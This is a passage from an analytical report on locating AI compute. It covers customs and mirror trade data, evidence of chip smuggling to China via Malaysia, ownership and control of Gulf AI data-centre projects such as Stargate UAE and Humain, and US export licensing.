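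Customs officers also record finished products without recording the chips inside them. Miller (2025), in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, estimates that the United States uses about $156 billion of semiconductors of all kinds a year, makes about $68 billion and imports about $40 billion as chips. The remaining $50 billion or so must arrive inside phones, computers, cars and other goods. The share missing from chip import records is probably higher for AI chips, because so many of them enter the country on boards or in servers.

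The choice of customs code can reverse a ranking. Miller's figures for 2023 show China taking 32% of the world's chip imports and the United States 3%. Anyone using these figures as a guide to AI would wrongly conclude that the United States hardly takes part. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 8542.31 as a proxy for AI accelerators, which comes close to the same mistake. Imports under that code were worth $304 billion in 2023, but most of the processors it covers have nothing to do with AI data centres.

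Taiwan exports most of the world's AI chips, but it can be hard to find in trade data. World Trade Atlas points out that BACI, a widely used set of harmonised trade data, includes Taiwan in a group called "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified) instead of listing it separately.

Shipment weights can help identify AI hardware, because AI servers are worth much more per kilogram than ordinary ones. An Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so at $300,000 it is worth roughly $2,300 a kilogram. An ordinary server that weighs 25 kilograms and costs $6,000 is worth $240 a kilogram. If the value per kilogram of a country's server imports jumps in a particular month, those imports probably include AI hardware. This method doesn't work when the sender has lied about a shipment's value.

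### Epoch AI's import database

Epoch AI launched a database of AI chip imports on 27 October 2026 and updated it on 12 November. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the database combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips are. Its main finding is that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

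A calculation of this kind has roughly the following form for each country:

compute added = (imports − re-exports) × AI share ÷ price per H100e + domestic production

The analyst starts with imports under the relevant customs codes and subtracts whatever left the country again. Without this subtraction, a GPU that went from Taiwan to Mexico and on to Texas inside a server would count once for Mexico and once for the United States. The analyst then applies the AI share to exclude ordinary computers and parts, divides by a price to convert dollars into computing capacity, and adds chips that never crossed a border, such as Huawei's chips for Chinese customers.

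Each step adds uncertainty. A hypothetical country might have $1 billion of net imports, of which 60% to 90% is AI hardware. If the chips cost $30,000 each, the price per H100e is $30,000 for H100s but $12,000 for Blackwells, because each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e. The estimate therefore ranges from 20,000 to 75,000 H100e, before allowing for the cost of the rest of the server.

National shares should be more reliable than these totals. If an analyst sets the price of a Blackwell 20% too high, the estimates for all countries that buy Blackwells fall together and their shares hardly change. China is the main exception because it has bought different chips, such as Nvidia's H20, which Epoch AI lists among the chips designed around US export controls. An H20 performs about 15% as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 and reportedly costs around $12,000, or $80,000 per H100e.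 By this measure, a dollar spent on H20s buys about a third as much compute as a dollar spent on H100s. Converting China's imports at the H100 price would therefore greatly overstate its capacity.

The 10% customs figure for China is one of several estimates. Chinese companies own just over 5% of world compute, according to Epoch AI's ownership data. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the share to which China has access at about an eighth, including capacity that Chinese companies rent through the cloud. The three figures differ partly because they cover different things. The ownership figure excludes smuggled chips, some of which Chinese import records may include, and the access figure includes foreign data centres, which the customs figure leaves out.

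The shares of the United States and China leave about 18% of world compute for all other countries, including those in Europe, the Gulf and South-East Asia, as well as India, Japan, South Korea and Canada. The compute Nvidia calls sovereign is an estimated 8 to 9% of the world total, so it would make up about half of that 18% if all of it were outside the United States and China. The proportion is lower if Nvidia counts sites such as Nebius's data centre in New Jersey as sovereign. The 18% share is small enough that one very large campus in the Gulf could visibly change it.

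### The Federal Reserve's trade figures

*The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a February 2026 Federal Reserve note, adds up the dollar value of world imports under three customs codes (8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30) but does not convert it into compute. These imports rose from $20.9 billion in July 2023 to $49.8 billion in July 2025. According to the note, the codes are only a rough guide to AI trade because they include products unrelated to AI and omit some AI products classified elsewhere.

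The second column below shows each economy's share in the first seven months of 2025. The third shows its share of the increase from the same months of 2023. This is a crude way to exclude ordinary computer parts, because trade in those probably changed much less.

| Importer | Share of imports, January–July 2025 | Share of the increase since 2023 | Share of compute since 2022 (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
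| United States | 40% | 49% | 72% |
| China and Hong Kong | 25% | 27% | About 10% |
| European Union | 8% | 5% | – |
| Mexico | 6% | 7% | – |
| Everyone else | 20% | 12% | – |

The American share is much lower in the trade figures than in Epoch AI's estimate, and the Chinese share is more than twice as high. Most of the difference probably comes from trade that the Federal Reserve's figures don't exclude. Factories in China import computer parts and export them in finished machines. Mexico's imports include boards that later enter the United States inside servers, so the world total counts them twice. The sum for China and Hong Kong may also include goods moving between the two, which Miller says inflates UN trade data. The figures are also in dollars, which overstates the importance of China's weaker chips. Imports into China and Hong Kong doubled to $18.7 billion in March 2025, the month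 before the United States restricted the H20, so buyers may have been stockpiling.

I would trust Epoch AI's shares more than these customs figures for locating compute, because Epoch AI at least attempts the necessary corrections. The customs figures are still useful for showing the direction of change. Monthly American imports under the three codes more than quadrupled between January 2022 and July 2025, while the EU's rose by 68%, to $4.5 billion. That is hard to reconcile with a large shift of AI hardware to Europe by mid-2025. The American boom has continued since, and AI hardware had helped Taiwan overtake mainland China as a supplier of goods to the United States by November 2026, according to Thailand Business News' *AI Hardware Boom Reshapes Global Trade as Taiwan Overtakes China* (2026).

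### Comparing both ends of a trade

Both the exporting and the importing country record most international shipments. Statisticians call these paired records mirror data. If both countries record the same goods in the same way, the totals should nearly match, so a large gap suggests that one side has missed or mislabelled something.

The Federal Reserve's note includes mirror data for trade between Taiwan and the United States, where there is little reason to hide AI chips. The monthly figures for January to July 2025 add up as follows.

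| Code | Taiwan's recorded exports to the US | US recorded imports from Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | $19.1 billion | $27.6 billion |
| 8471.80 | $32.7 billion | $8.8 billion |
| 8473.30 | $9.6 billion | $23.0 billion |
| Total | $61.5 billion | $59.4 billion |

The two countries' totals across the three codes are within 4% of each other, but Taiwan recorded almost four times as much as the United States under 8471.80. They evidently put many of the same goods under different codes. The gap between the totals was larger for the whole of 2024, when Taiwan's was about 15% higher. A gap in a single code is therefore weak evidence of anything unusual, and even a 15% gap across all three can arise in ordinary trade.

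### The gap between Malaysia and China

The gap between Malaysian and Chinese records is much larger. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's Epoch AI analysis, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The $3.2 billion difference is 84% of the imports China recorded.

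Smuggling could explain why chips appear in China's import records but not in Malaysia's export records. Selling restricted chips to China breaks American rules and, since 2025, may also break Malaysia's permit rule, so a smuggler has a motive to mislabel them on export. The buyer has had less reason to lie on import because the chips were mostly legal to bring into China. But a gap can also have several innocent causes.

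| Innocent explanation | How much of the $3.2 billion it could explain |
|---|---|
| China's figure includes freight and insurance | About $0.06 billion, if they add 10% |
| Goods left Malaysia before the period began | About $0.16 billion, if a whole month's trade slipped |
| The two countries used different codes | Possibly a lot |
| Malaysian-made servers went through another country | Possibly a lot |
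| Malaysia did not count lawful transit or free-zone goods | Possibly a lot |

Freight and timing together account for at most about $0.2 billion, which leaves about $3 billion unexplained. Different customs codes are a more serious possibility, given how much Taiwan and the United States disagree about theirs. An analyst can check this by comparing the records for all computer equipment and parts. If Malaysia recorded an extra $3 billion of "computer parts" going to China, that would explain most of the difference.

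A server's route affects the mirror gap even more, because China attributes imports to their country of origin. If a Malaysian factory builds a server and a Singapore dealer sells it to China, China should record an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia would record an export to Singapore. Both records would be correct, but the gap would equal the server's full value. The same rule also complicates the smuggling explanation, because a Taiwanese server that merely passed through Malaysia should count in China as Taiwanese. It would add to the gap only if its declaration gave Malaysia as the origin, either because somebody did further assembly there or because the importer filled in the form wrongly.

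Juniewicz describes the pattern as "consistent with" smuggling, which seems about right. The seizures in Kuala Lumpur make it more plausible that diversion explains a good part of the gap, because they show people using Malaysia to disguise this kind of cargo. But diversion would account for $3 billion of the gap only if freight and timing were the only innocent explanations. Total smuggling could also be larger than the gap, because servers falsely described at both export and import do not appear in it.

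The gap is also hard to convert into a number of chips because server prices vary. The 30 servers seized in October were worth about $407,000 each, and the 72 seized in June were worth about $179,000 each at the same exchange rate. If every server held eight chips, $3.2 billion would pay for roughly 63,000 chips at the higher price or 143,000 at the lower one. Both figures are well below Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for all smuggling into China through 2025, although that estimate is in H100 equivalents (H100e) rather than chips.

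Taiwan's export records cover the other half of the route, from Taiwan to Malaysia. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports that Taiwan shipped $6.45 billion of GPUs to Malaysia in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. TrendForce was relaying a news site that quoted a post on X, and the product codes cannot confirm that the goods were Nvidia GPUs. Even so, the rise is too large to be noise. Some commentators read it as evidence of rerouting to China, but Malaysia was also building a lot of data centres. The gap with China equals less than 30% of the $11.3 billion that Taiwan shipped in those 16 months, so on these figures most of the equipment either stayed in Malaysia or went somewhere other than China.

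### Finding government purchases in the figures

Published customs totals do not identify the buyers. South Korea's import figures for December 2025 should include the first batch of government GPUs, but they also include servers for Samsung, Naver and every other private buyer. When cloud companies import chips under a government contract and keep a third for their own services, as in the Korean purchase of 2026, the public and private chips may be listed on the same customs declaration.

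Customs declarations do include names, and data companies sell shipment-level records for some countries. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used such records from South-East Asia and elsewhere to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or 0.4% of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the documents, so the true flow was almost certainly larger. Trade records have also linked one Singapore-based company, Megaspeed, to $4.6 billion of imports.

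Shipment records could identify a state-linked buyer in the same way, but only if the buyer imported the chips itself. The customs form often names a distributor, a freight company or a server assembler instead, and it need not name the operator or the tenant.

Customs records can also mislead about which country the chips are for. The French company Eviden built Germany's JUPITER supercomputer and has its factory in Angers, so many of JUPITER's Nvidia modules presumably entered the EU as French imports. The Emirates' import records would not include G42's first Condor Galaxy machines, which went into American data centres.

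Customs data are more useful in a small country with one large project. If Armenia normally imports a few million dollars of servers a month and then imports $200 million, an analyst can reasonably connect the jump to Firebird, the regional cloud company that Nvidia names as part of its sovereign business. In South Korea, an extra $200 million would not stand out from normal monthly imports.

Trade figures are published at very different speeds. Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin* (2025) for April came out on 20 May, and Taiwan's figures for the same month were circulating by 12 May. International datasets are much slower. The Federal Reserve's note of February 2026 stopped at July 2025, and OEC's page, dated March 2026, stopped at 2023. A two-year delay matters for sovereign programmes because some chip generations are superseded in less time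 than that. When a buyer's own figures are late or lack detail, Taiwan's monthly export figures are the best substitute, though they miss servers that reach the buyer through Mexico, Singapore or the United States.

Under the UN's guidelines for trade statistics, countries should count goods that governments buy, including military goods. The main exception is goods that a government sends to its own embassies and forces abroad. The guidelines also allow statistical offices to hide figures that would reveal an individual trader's business. In the EU, a company can request this, and the office then typically moves the shipment into a broader product group or withholds the partner country. A state-backed company that is its country's only large importer of AI servers would have a good argument for confidentiality, so a blank or unusually low entry for a small country is poor evidence that no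 chips arrived.

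## Contracts in the Gulf: who owns, runs and uses the chips

Customs declarations often name only the distributor or freight company that brought the chips in. The companies behind the largest AI projects in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have said much more about themselves and one another in press releases, government statements and interviews, but they have not published the contracts. It is fairly easy to find out who will operate a data centre, but much harder to learn who paid for the chips or holds title to them.

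### G42, Khazna and MGX

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group founded in 2018, leads the UAE's biggest AI projects. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Sheikh Tahnoun also controls the company, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

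The state's own shareholding appears to be smaller. Khan, in *UAE's Mubadala takes stake in Abu Dhabi AI firm Group 42*, reported that Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, acquired a minority stake in G42 in exchange for two of its technology businesses. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake are also shareholders. When Silver Lake invested, it listed Mubadala's chief executive and the chairman of Abu Dhabi's finance department among G42's directors. Ithildin, an anonymous online dossier, traces G42's ownership to Sheikh Tahnoun through Royal Group. G42 therefore counts as a state-linked buyer mainly because senior officials direct it, and the public evidence does not establish that it is state-owned.

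Khazna Data Centers, one of the two businesses that Mubadala handed over, is G42's data-centre company. In early 2025 the telecoms group e& agreed to sell its 40% of Khazna to G42 for $2.2 billion, according to Middle East AI News' *Khazna welcomes MGX & Silverlake as e& makes $2.2 billion exit*. That price values the whole company at $5.5 billion. Khazna Data Centers (2025) announced at the end of March that MGX and Silver Lake had become minority shareholders.

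Sheikh Tahnoun also chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI. MGX has invested in OpenAI and was one of the first backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme in the United States. Ithildin's *MGX Fund Management Limited* cites a July 2025 filing with the US securities regulator that shows two chains of ownership, one through Mubadala and one through G42, each with a stake of 50 to 75%. If both figures refer to MGX's holding company, each side must own exactly half. G42 would then own part of Khazna directly and another part through MGX. The dossier is only a lead, but the filing is public. Treating G42, Khazna and MGX as independent parties to a deal would be a serious mistake.

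### G42's Chinese ties

G42 used to work closely with Chinese companies. It set up Covid-19 testing with the genomics company BGI, ran vaccine trials with Sinopharm, used Huawei equipment and held shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In January 2024 the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on G42.

G42 had already begun to cut its ties to China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware, and two months later the newspaper reported that G42 had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoun also chairs, reportedly took over G42's China-focused fund, which would keep the fund within the group of companies he chairs.

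Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment followed in April 2024. It came with an agreement on cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. The two companies drew up the agreement in consultation with both governments, and *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, published by the UAE Embassy, describes its standards as binding. In 2025, according to Reuters, the UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for access to American technology.

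G42 is also piloting a monitoring system called a Common Operating Picture. The embassy, which is promoting the partnership, says the system lets US officials see in real time who is using American chips in the UAE. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, has praised the system and called it voluntary. It would be a considerable concession if it works as described, but G42 runs it and no independent test of it is public.

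American worries about China extend to Saudi Arabia. Fortune (2025) noted that the kingdom has defence technology agreements with China and that the state oil company, Aramco, has been open about using models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek.

### Stargate UAE

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus, American companies would help operate it, and the computing capacity would be for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers.

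Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of the campus. *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a statement on the UAE president's website, names G42 as the builder and OpenAI and Oracle as the operators. Nvidia is supplying its GB300 systems, and Cisco and SoftBank are partners. Reuters puts the cost at $30 billion.

The partners have been vaguer about who pays for what. OODA Loop, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says G42 will fund construction of the buildings. This leaves open who buys the chips, which normally cost far more than the buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in its data-centre database, lists G42 as the "likely" owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* also includes a promise of Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites.

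The first phase is 200 megawatts. Gulf Today (2025) reported that this would support about 1,400 GB300 servers, or 100,000 chips, based on the research firm TrendForce's estimate that a 72-chip server draws about 140 kilowatts. Epoch AI puts the computing power of the same phase at 253,000 H100 equivalents and projects 2.02 million for the full gigawatt. The full gigawatt would provide eight times the compute for five times the power because later chips do more work per watt.

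On 8 December 2026 Khazna said it had finished the two buildings for the first phase. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site is entering commissioning, the testing that comes before a data centre opens. So the 200 megawatts that the partners had promised for 2026 were not yet in service with three weeks of the year left. The UAE embassy's page gives a figure of 500 megawatts for 2026, which looks out of reach. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that Khazna is also about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, which is more than a year late according to Epoch AI.

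The UAE's ambassador in Washington confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived in the country, but the embassy's account gives neither their number nor their destination. The campus buildings were unfinished then, so the chips may have gone somewhere else.

The rest of the gigawatt depends partly on how many chips each buyer may import. The whole country could import up to 500,000 top Nvidia chips a year, according to Reuters' sources cited by the Arab Times, and Epoch AI reads the reported agreements as allowing G42 or Oracle 100,000 of them a year. Judging by Saudi plans, Vera Rubin chips need about 3.3 kilowatts each, so the remaining 800 megawatts would power about 240,000 chips, more than two years of that allowance. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt by January 2028, 13 months after the first phase. Either that date is too early or other approved buyers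 will have to import many of the chips, in which case the cluster will have several owners.

### Humain

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), launched Humain as the national AI company in May 2025. In October that year, PIF and Aramco (2025) announced a plan for Aramco to take a "significant minority stake" while PIF kept the majority. *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), a blog post by Nexithon Technologies, puts Aramco's share at 49%. The exact figure matters little for state control, because the Saudi state and PIF own nearly all of Aramco.

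Humain has announced far more capacity than it has built, and its announcements overlap. Its first agreement with Nvidia, in May 2025, was for up to 500 megawatts over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips. Six months later it announced a three-year plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs or other "AI infrastructure technologies" in Saudi Arabia and the United States. At the same time it announced a project with xAI for a data centre of about 500 megawatts, and one with Amazon's cloud division, AWS, for up to 150,000 accelerators in Riyadh.

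In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia added a plan for 84 megawatts and about 27,000 chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) notes that Humain did not say whether this capacity is part of its earlier targets or additional to them, so adding the announcements together could count some capacity twice. The new chips would equal less than 5% of the 600,000 GPUs.

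The 84-megawatt plan gives unusual detail about who will use the chips. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), 50 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer. EconoTimes' summary of the same report adds that Humain's own cloud will get 20 megawatts of Vera Rubin chips. The first phase is another 14 megawatts, with about 6,000 of the current B300 chips. If the parties reach a final agreement, most of the planned capacity in this "sovereign" purchase by a Saudi state company would therefore go to a foreign tenant.

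| Project | Announced | State of work in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW, with 200 MW due in 2026 | Two buildings finished, commissioning under way |
| Khazna, Ajman | 100 MW | Close to delivery |
| Humain with Nvidia | Up to 500 MW (May 2025), up to 600,000 GPUs (November 2025), 84 MW (October 2026) | A cloud service on B300 chips is running, size undisclosed |
| Humain with AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | A cluster of MI355X chips is running, size undisclosed |
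| Humain with Qualcomm | 200 MW from 2026 | No public report of a working site |
| Humain with DataVolt, at Oxagon | 1.5 GW | First 100 MW under construction |

The AMD project began as a $10 billion agreement for 500 megawatts. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that the first system is serving customers and that the partners plan up to 250 megawatts more from 2027. Work has started on the newest site, at Oxagon on the Red Sea coast (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026* reports that Humain was also building 100 megawatts each in Riyadh and Dammam and planned to open both in early 2026. It is unclear how much of that capacity is in service.

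Humain told Middle East AI News that customers were using more than 90% of its Nvidia cluster. The Saudi commerce ministry is among the first customers. That usage rate is much higher than South Korea's government chips have reached, but Humain has not published the cluster's size, and a cluster of a few hundred chips would be easy to fill.

Some of the financing is better documented. On 8 November 2026 Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund signed two loan agreements with Humain, worth up to $667 million in total. Nexithon Technologies reports that up to $293 million is for GPUs in 25 megawatts of capacity, and up to $373 million is for grid connections that could eventually supply 1 gigawatt. At the density of Humain's B300 plan, 25 megawatts would hold about 10,700 chips, so the GPU financing comes to up to roughly $27,000 per chip. South Korea's government paid about three times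 as much per GPU, so the Saudi financing probably covers only part of the hardware and somebody else is paying for the rest.

### The five tracking questions

The table shows who pays for, owns, runs and uses each of four batches of chips, and where the chips are. A blank cell means no public document settles that point.

| Chips | Who paid? | Who owns them? | Where are they? | Who operates them? | Who uses them? |
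|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | | | Planned for Abu Dhabi | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI |
| Humain's Nvidia cloud | | | Saudi Arabia | Humain | Saudi commerce ministry and others |
| Humain's AMD cluster | | | Saudi Arabia | | |
| Humain's planned 50 MW of Vera Rubin | | | Planned for Saudi Arabia | | An unnamed American company |

The payment and ownership columns are empty, though we can make reasonable guesses for some cells. Humain probably owns the chips in its own cloud, and Epoch AI may well be right about G42. But the partners could also have used a leasing company or joint venture, as data-centre developers often do in the United States. For anyone trying to measure what Gulf governments own, these gaps matter more than uncertainty about the number of chips.

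### The levers of control

Even a complete table would not settle who controls a data centre, because control has several parts and different organisations can hold them.

Legal title gives its holder the right to sell the chips, pledge them to a bank or refuse to renew a lease, but it doesn't give quick control over them. An owner who has rented out a cluster for several years normally has to honour the contract, and an American owner with machines in Abu Dhabi would need Emirati cooperation to move them to the United States.

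The host has physical possession of the chips, so it controls the doors, cooling and electricity, and can stop every job in a building within minutes by cutting the power. Using the machines for its own purposes would be harder, but probably not very hard. A host that expelled the operator could erase the servers and install its own software. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its GPUs have no kill switches, and anyone can download its standard drivers. The host would not necessarily get the tenant's models or data, however, if the encryption keys were kept abroad.

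The operating software gives more precise control. Its administrators decide which accounts may run jobs, and even from another continent they can suspend one customer without affecting the rest. Microsoft did something like this in September 2025, when it disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after press reports of mass surveillance. OpenAI and Oracle should have this control at Stargate UAE, and Humain has it in its own cloud.

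A tenant can always stop using the machines by moving its work elsewhere. The rental contract then determines who can use them next. It might let the owner offer them to anyone, or only to companies on an approved list. The US government's terms for the Abu Dhabi campus suggest the second arrangement, but those terms come from a press release, and the contract is confidential.

The operator also has to obey its home country's laws. The US CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, requires communications and cloud providers under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" when they receive a valid legal order, even if the data are stored abroad. It would apply to data that Oracle holds for a customer in Abu Dhabi. The Act lets a provider challenge an order that conflicts with another country's law if that country has a special agreement with the United States.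 Britain and Australia have such agreements, but neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has announced one. Without an agreement, a provider can still ask a court to weigh the conflict between the two countries' laws.

The CLOUD Act covers only the disclosure of data, though it is often cited as proof of American control over foreign data centres. It gives US officials no power to switch off a chip or choose who uses it, and a provider that does not hold the encryption keys may have nothing readable to hand over. Sanctions and export rules are better suited to stopping a use because they can forbid an American operator from serving a particular customer. The CLOUD Act may also apply to Humain, a Saudi company. NVIDIA's May 2025 announcement describes Humain as having a presence in the United States, and American courts can claim jurisdiction over a foreign provider that does enough business there.

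Finally, Nvidia can withhold spare parts, software updates and new chips, and the US government can order it to. Withholding them affects installed machines only slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, it recorded 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs or their memory in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost only about 9% of its chips in a year at that rate. Refusing to sell new chips is a much stronger threat, because a data centre full of old ones gradually becomes uncompetitive.

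### Which party could stop a given use

The same levers produce quite different results at different sites, as four cases show. The last is hypothetical.

| Use | Who could stop it quickly | Who could only make it harder over time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI serves its customers from Abu Dhabi | OpenAI, Oracle, G42, the Emirati government, or the US government by an order to the American companies | Nvidia |
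| An Emirati ministry rents capacity there from an American provider | The same parties, and the provider | Nvidia |
| A Saudi ministry runs its software in Humain's cloud | Humain or the Saudi government | Nvidia and the US government |
| A host government seizes a site and runs its own models | Nobody outside the country, short of an attack | Nvidia and the US government |

Almost any of the main parties at Stargate UAE can stop a use of the chips, but none can easily force it to continue. The UAE can switch off OpenAI's servers, for example, but it cannot make OpenAI run a model there. In Humain's cloud, the Saudi side could stop a use or keep it going on its own, at least until it needed new hardware.

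### Two readings of the deals

American officials have presented the Emirati deal as keeping control in American hands. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the United States would authorise advanced data centres in the UAE only if they worked with approved operators, such as Microsoft, Google, Oracle or OpenAI. The National (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, thought inspectors could easily check for diversion because AI servers are so large, and "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase". On this view, G42 mostly leases data-centre space to American operators.

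Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, warned that the campus could undermine AI development in America. His objection applies even if no chips are smuggled, because American companies will have put important capacity where another government controls the land and the power supply.

Aramco's history partly supports this view. American oil companies once owned and ran it, but the Saudi government bought a quarter of it in 1973 and had all of it by 1980. The analogy has a serious weakness, because an oil field can produce for decades, while AI chips lose most of their value within several years and their replacements come from American designers. A government that seized a cluster in 2027 would have an outdated one by the early 2030s and would probably have lost its supplier.

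Land, power plants and grid connections last much longer than chips, so they are probably a better source of lasting leverage. Saudi Arabia's recent loans are consistent with this, since more than half of the money is for the grid.

A host's leverage also depends on how much its tenant needs the site. The first phase of Stargate UAE would equal about 15% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of what it uses now. Losing that would hurt OpenAI but not cripple it. The full gigawatt, at 2.02 million H100e, would exceed all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

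The American reading therefore seems right about the day-to-day use of the first phase, if the contracts match the public statements. It is much weaker for Humain's own cloud, which a state company operates. The possession argument becomes stronger as the sites grow.

The two sides are also investing in each other, so both would lose more from a sudden break. In November 2026 OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services. Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Jim Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). An Emirati fund that owned shares in OpenAI would lose money if the UAE cut off the company's servers. It would also have a shareholder's influence over OpenAI, which control over the data centre does not provide.

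### The Iran war

A party outside these contracts can also stop a data centre. After American and Israeli air strikes on Iran began in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two AWS data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Reuters reported that AWS's services in the region were still disrupted in September.

Iran also threatened technology sites by name. In March its Revolutionary Guards declared facilities linked to 18 American technology companies legitimate targets. 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026) lists Oracle and Cisco, two of Stargate UAE's partners, among the companies. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing the Stargate UAE site. Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and was itself a target.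 There are no public reports of damage to Stargate UAE or to Humain's data centres.

The UAE has since been revising its plans. Four of Reuters' sources expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile campus. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. The sources expected the first phase to continue with some extra protection, and G42 said work was going ahead as planned. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final decision, or how the changes would affect costs and timing.

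Saudi Arabia has announced no comparable redesign. In September the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported that Humain was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors and still planned to deliver more than 6 gigawatts on schedule despite the war. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reported that AWS was still preparing to open its Saudi cloud region in 2026.

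Dispersing the Emirati chips would make them harder to track as well as harder to attack. Epoch AI could follow the first two buildings from land clearing to partial construction because they stood on open desert. Its latest high-resolution image dates from November 2025, before the war. Analysts who estimate a site's capacity from its cooling equipment would see much less of that equipment at an underground data centre and would depend more on what G42 and its partners chose to disclose.

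## Export licences and what they record

G42 and Humain keep their contracts private, but a US agency has files on the advanced chips they import. The US requires a licence to export these chips to the Gulf, and the applicant must tell the government who is buying them, how many the buyer wants and what they will be used for. No other record covers a state-linked purchase so directly. However, the files are confidential, and because a licence only gives permission to ship, the licence alone does not show how many chips arrived.

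### What a licence contains

Exporters apply to BIS, the Commerce Department's licensing agency, through an online form. They name the purchaser, any intermediate consignee (such as a distributor that handles the goods on the way), the ultimate consignee that receives them, and the end user if that is a different organisation. Chipmakers' accounts and customs declarations often show only one of these parties. Exporters also give the product's control classification, quantity, price and intended use. The form has no separate entry for a tenant that later rents the chips.

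Officials from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy review licence applications and can attach conditions. Licences are generally valid for four years, and exporters leave a substantial number partly unused, according to a BIS statement in VnExpress' *US approved 192 licenses for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022*. Approved values can therefore be much higher than sales. Between November 2020 and April 2021, suppliers to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC received licences worth nearly $42 billion, although SMIC's revenue for all of 2021 was about $5.4 billion.

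The public rarely sees this information. Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act protects licence information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) explains that the agency releases it to the chair or ranking member of a relevant congressional committee on request. The committee may publish it only after deciding that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. Companies can also disclose their own licences, as Microsoft has done for the UAE.

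Approval, shipment and installation are separate events, and each leaves different evidence. An exporter shipping from the United States has to file an electronic declaration that cites the licence. But most AI chips are made in Taiwan and may reach the Gulf without passing through the United States. US customs then has no declaration for them, and BIS depends on whatever reports the licence conditions require. Nobody has to amend the licence when the chips are switched on.

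### From the 2022 controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to China. The original test combined a chip's arithmetic speed with the speed of its links to other chips, so Nvidia made versions with slower links that it could sell without a licence. A year later, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that test with one based mainly on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

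TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × the length of each operation in bits

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so one H100 equivalent (H100e) is roughly 15,800 TPP. This conversion makes it possible to compare limits in the rules with estimates of compute. The licensing threshold is 4,800 TPP, or lower for small, dense chips.

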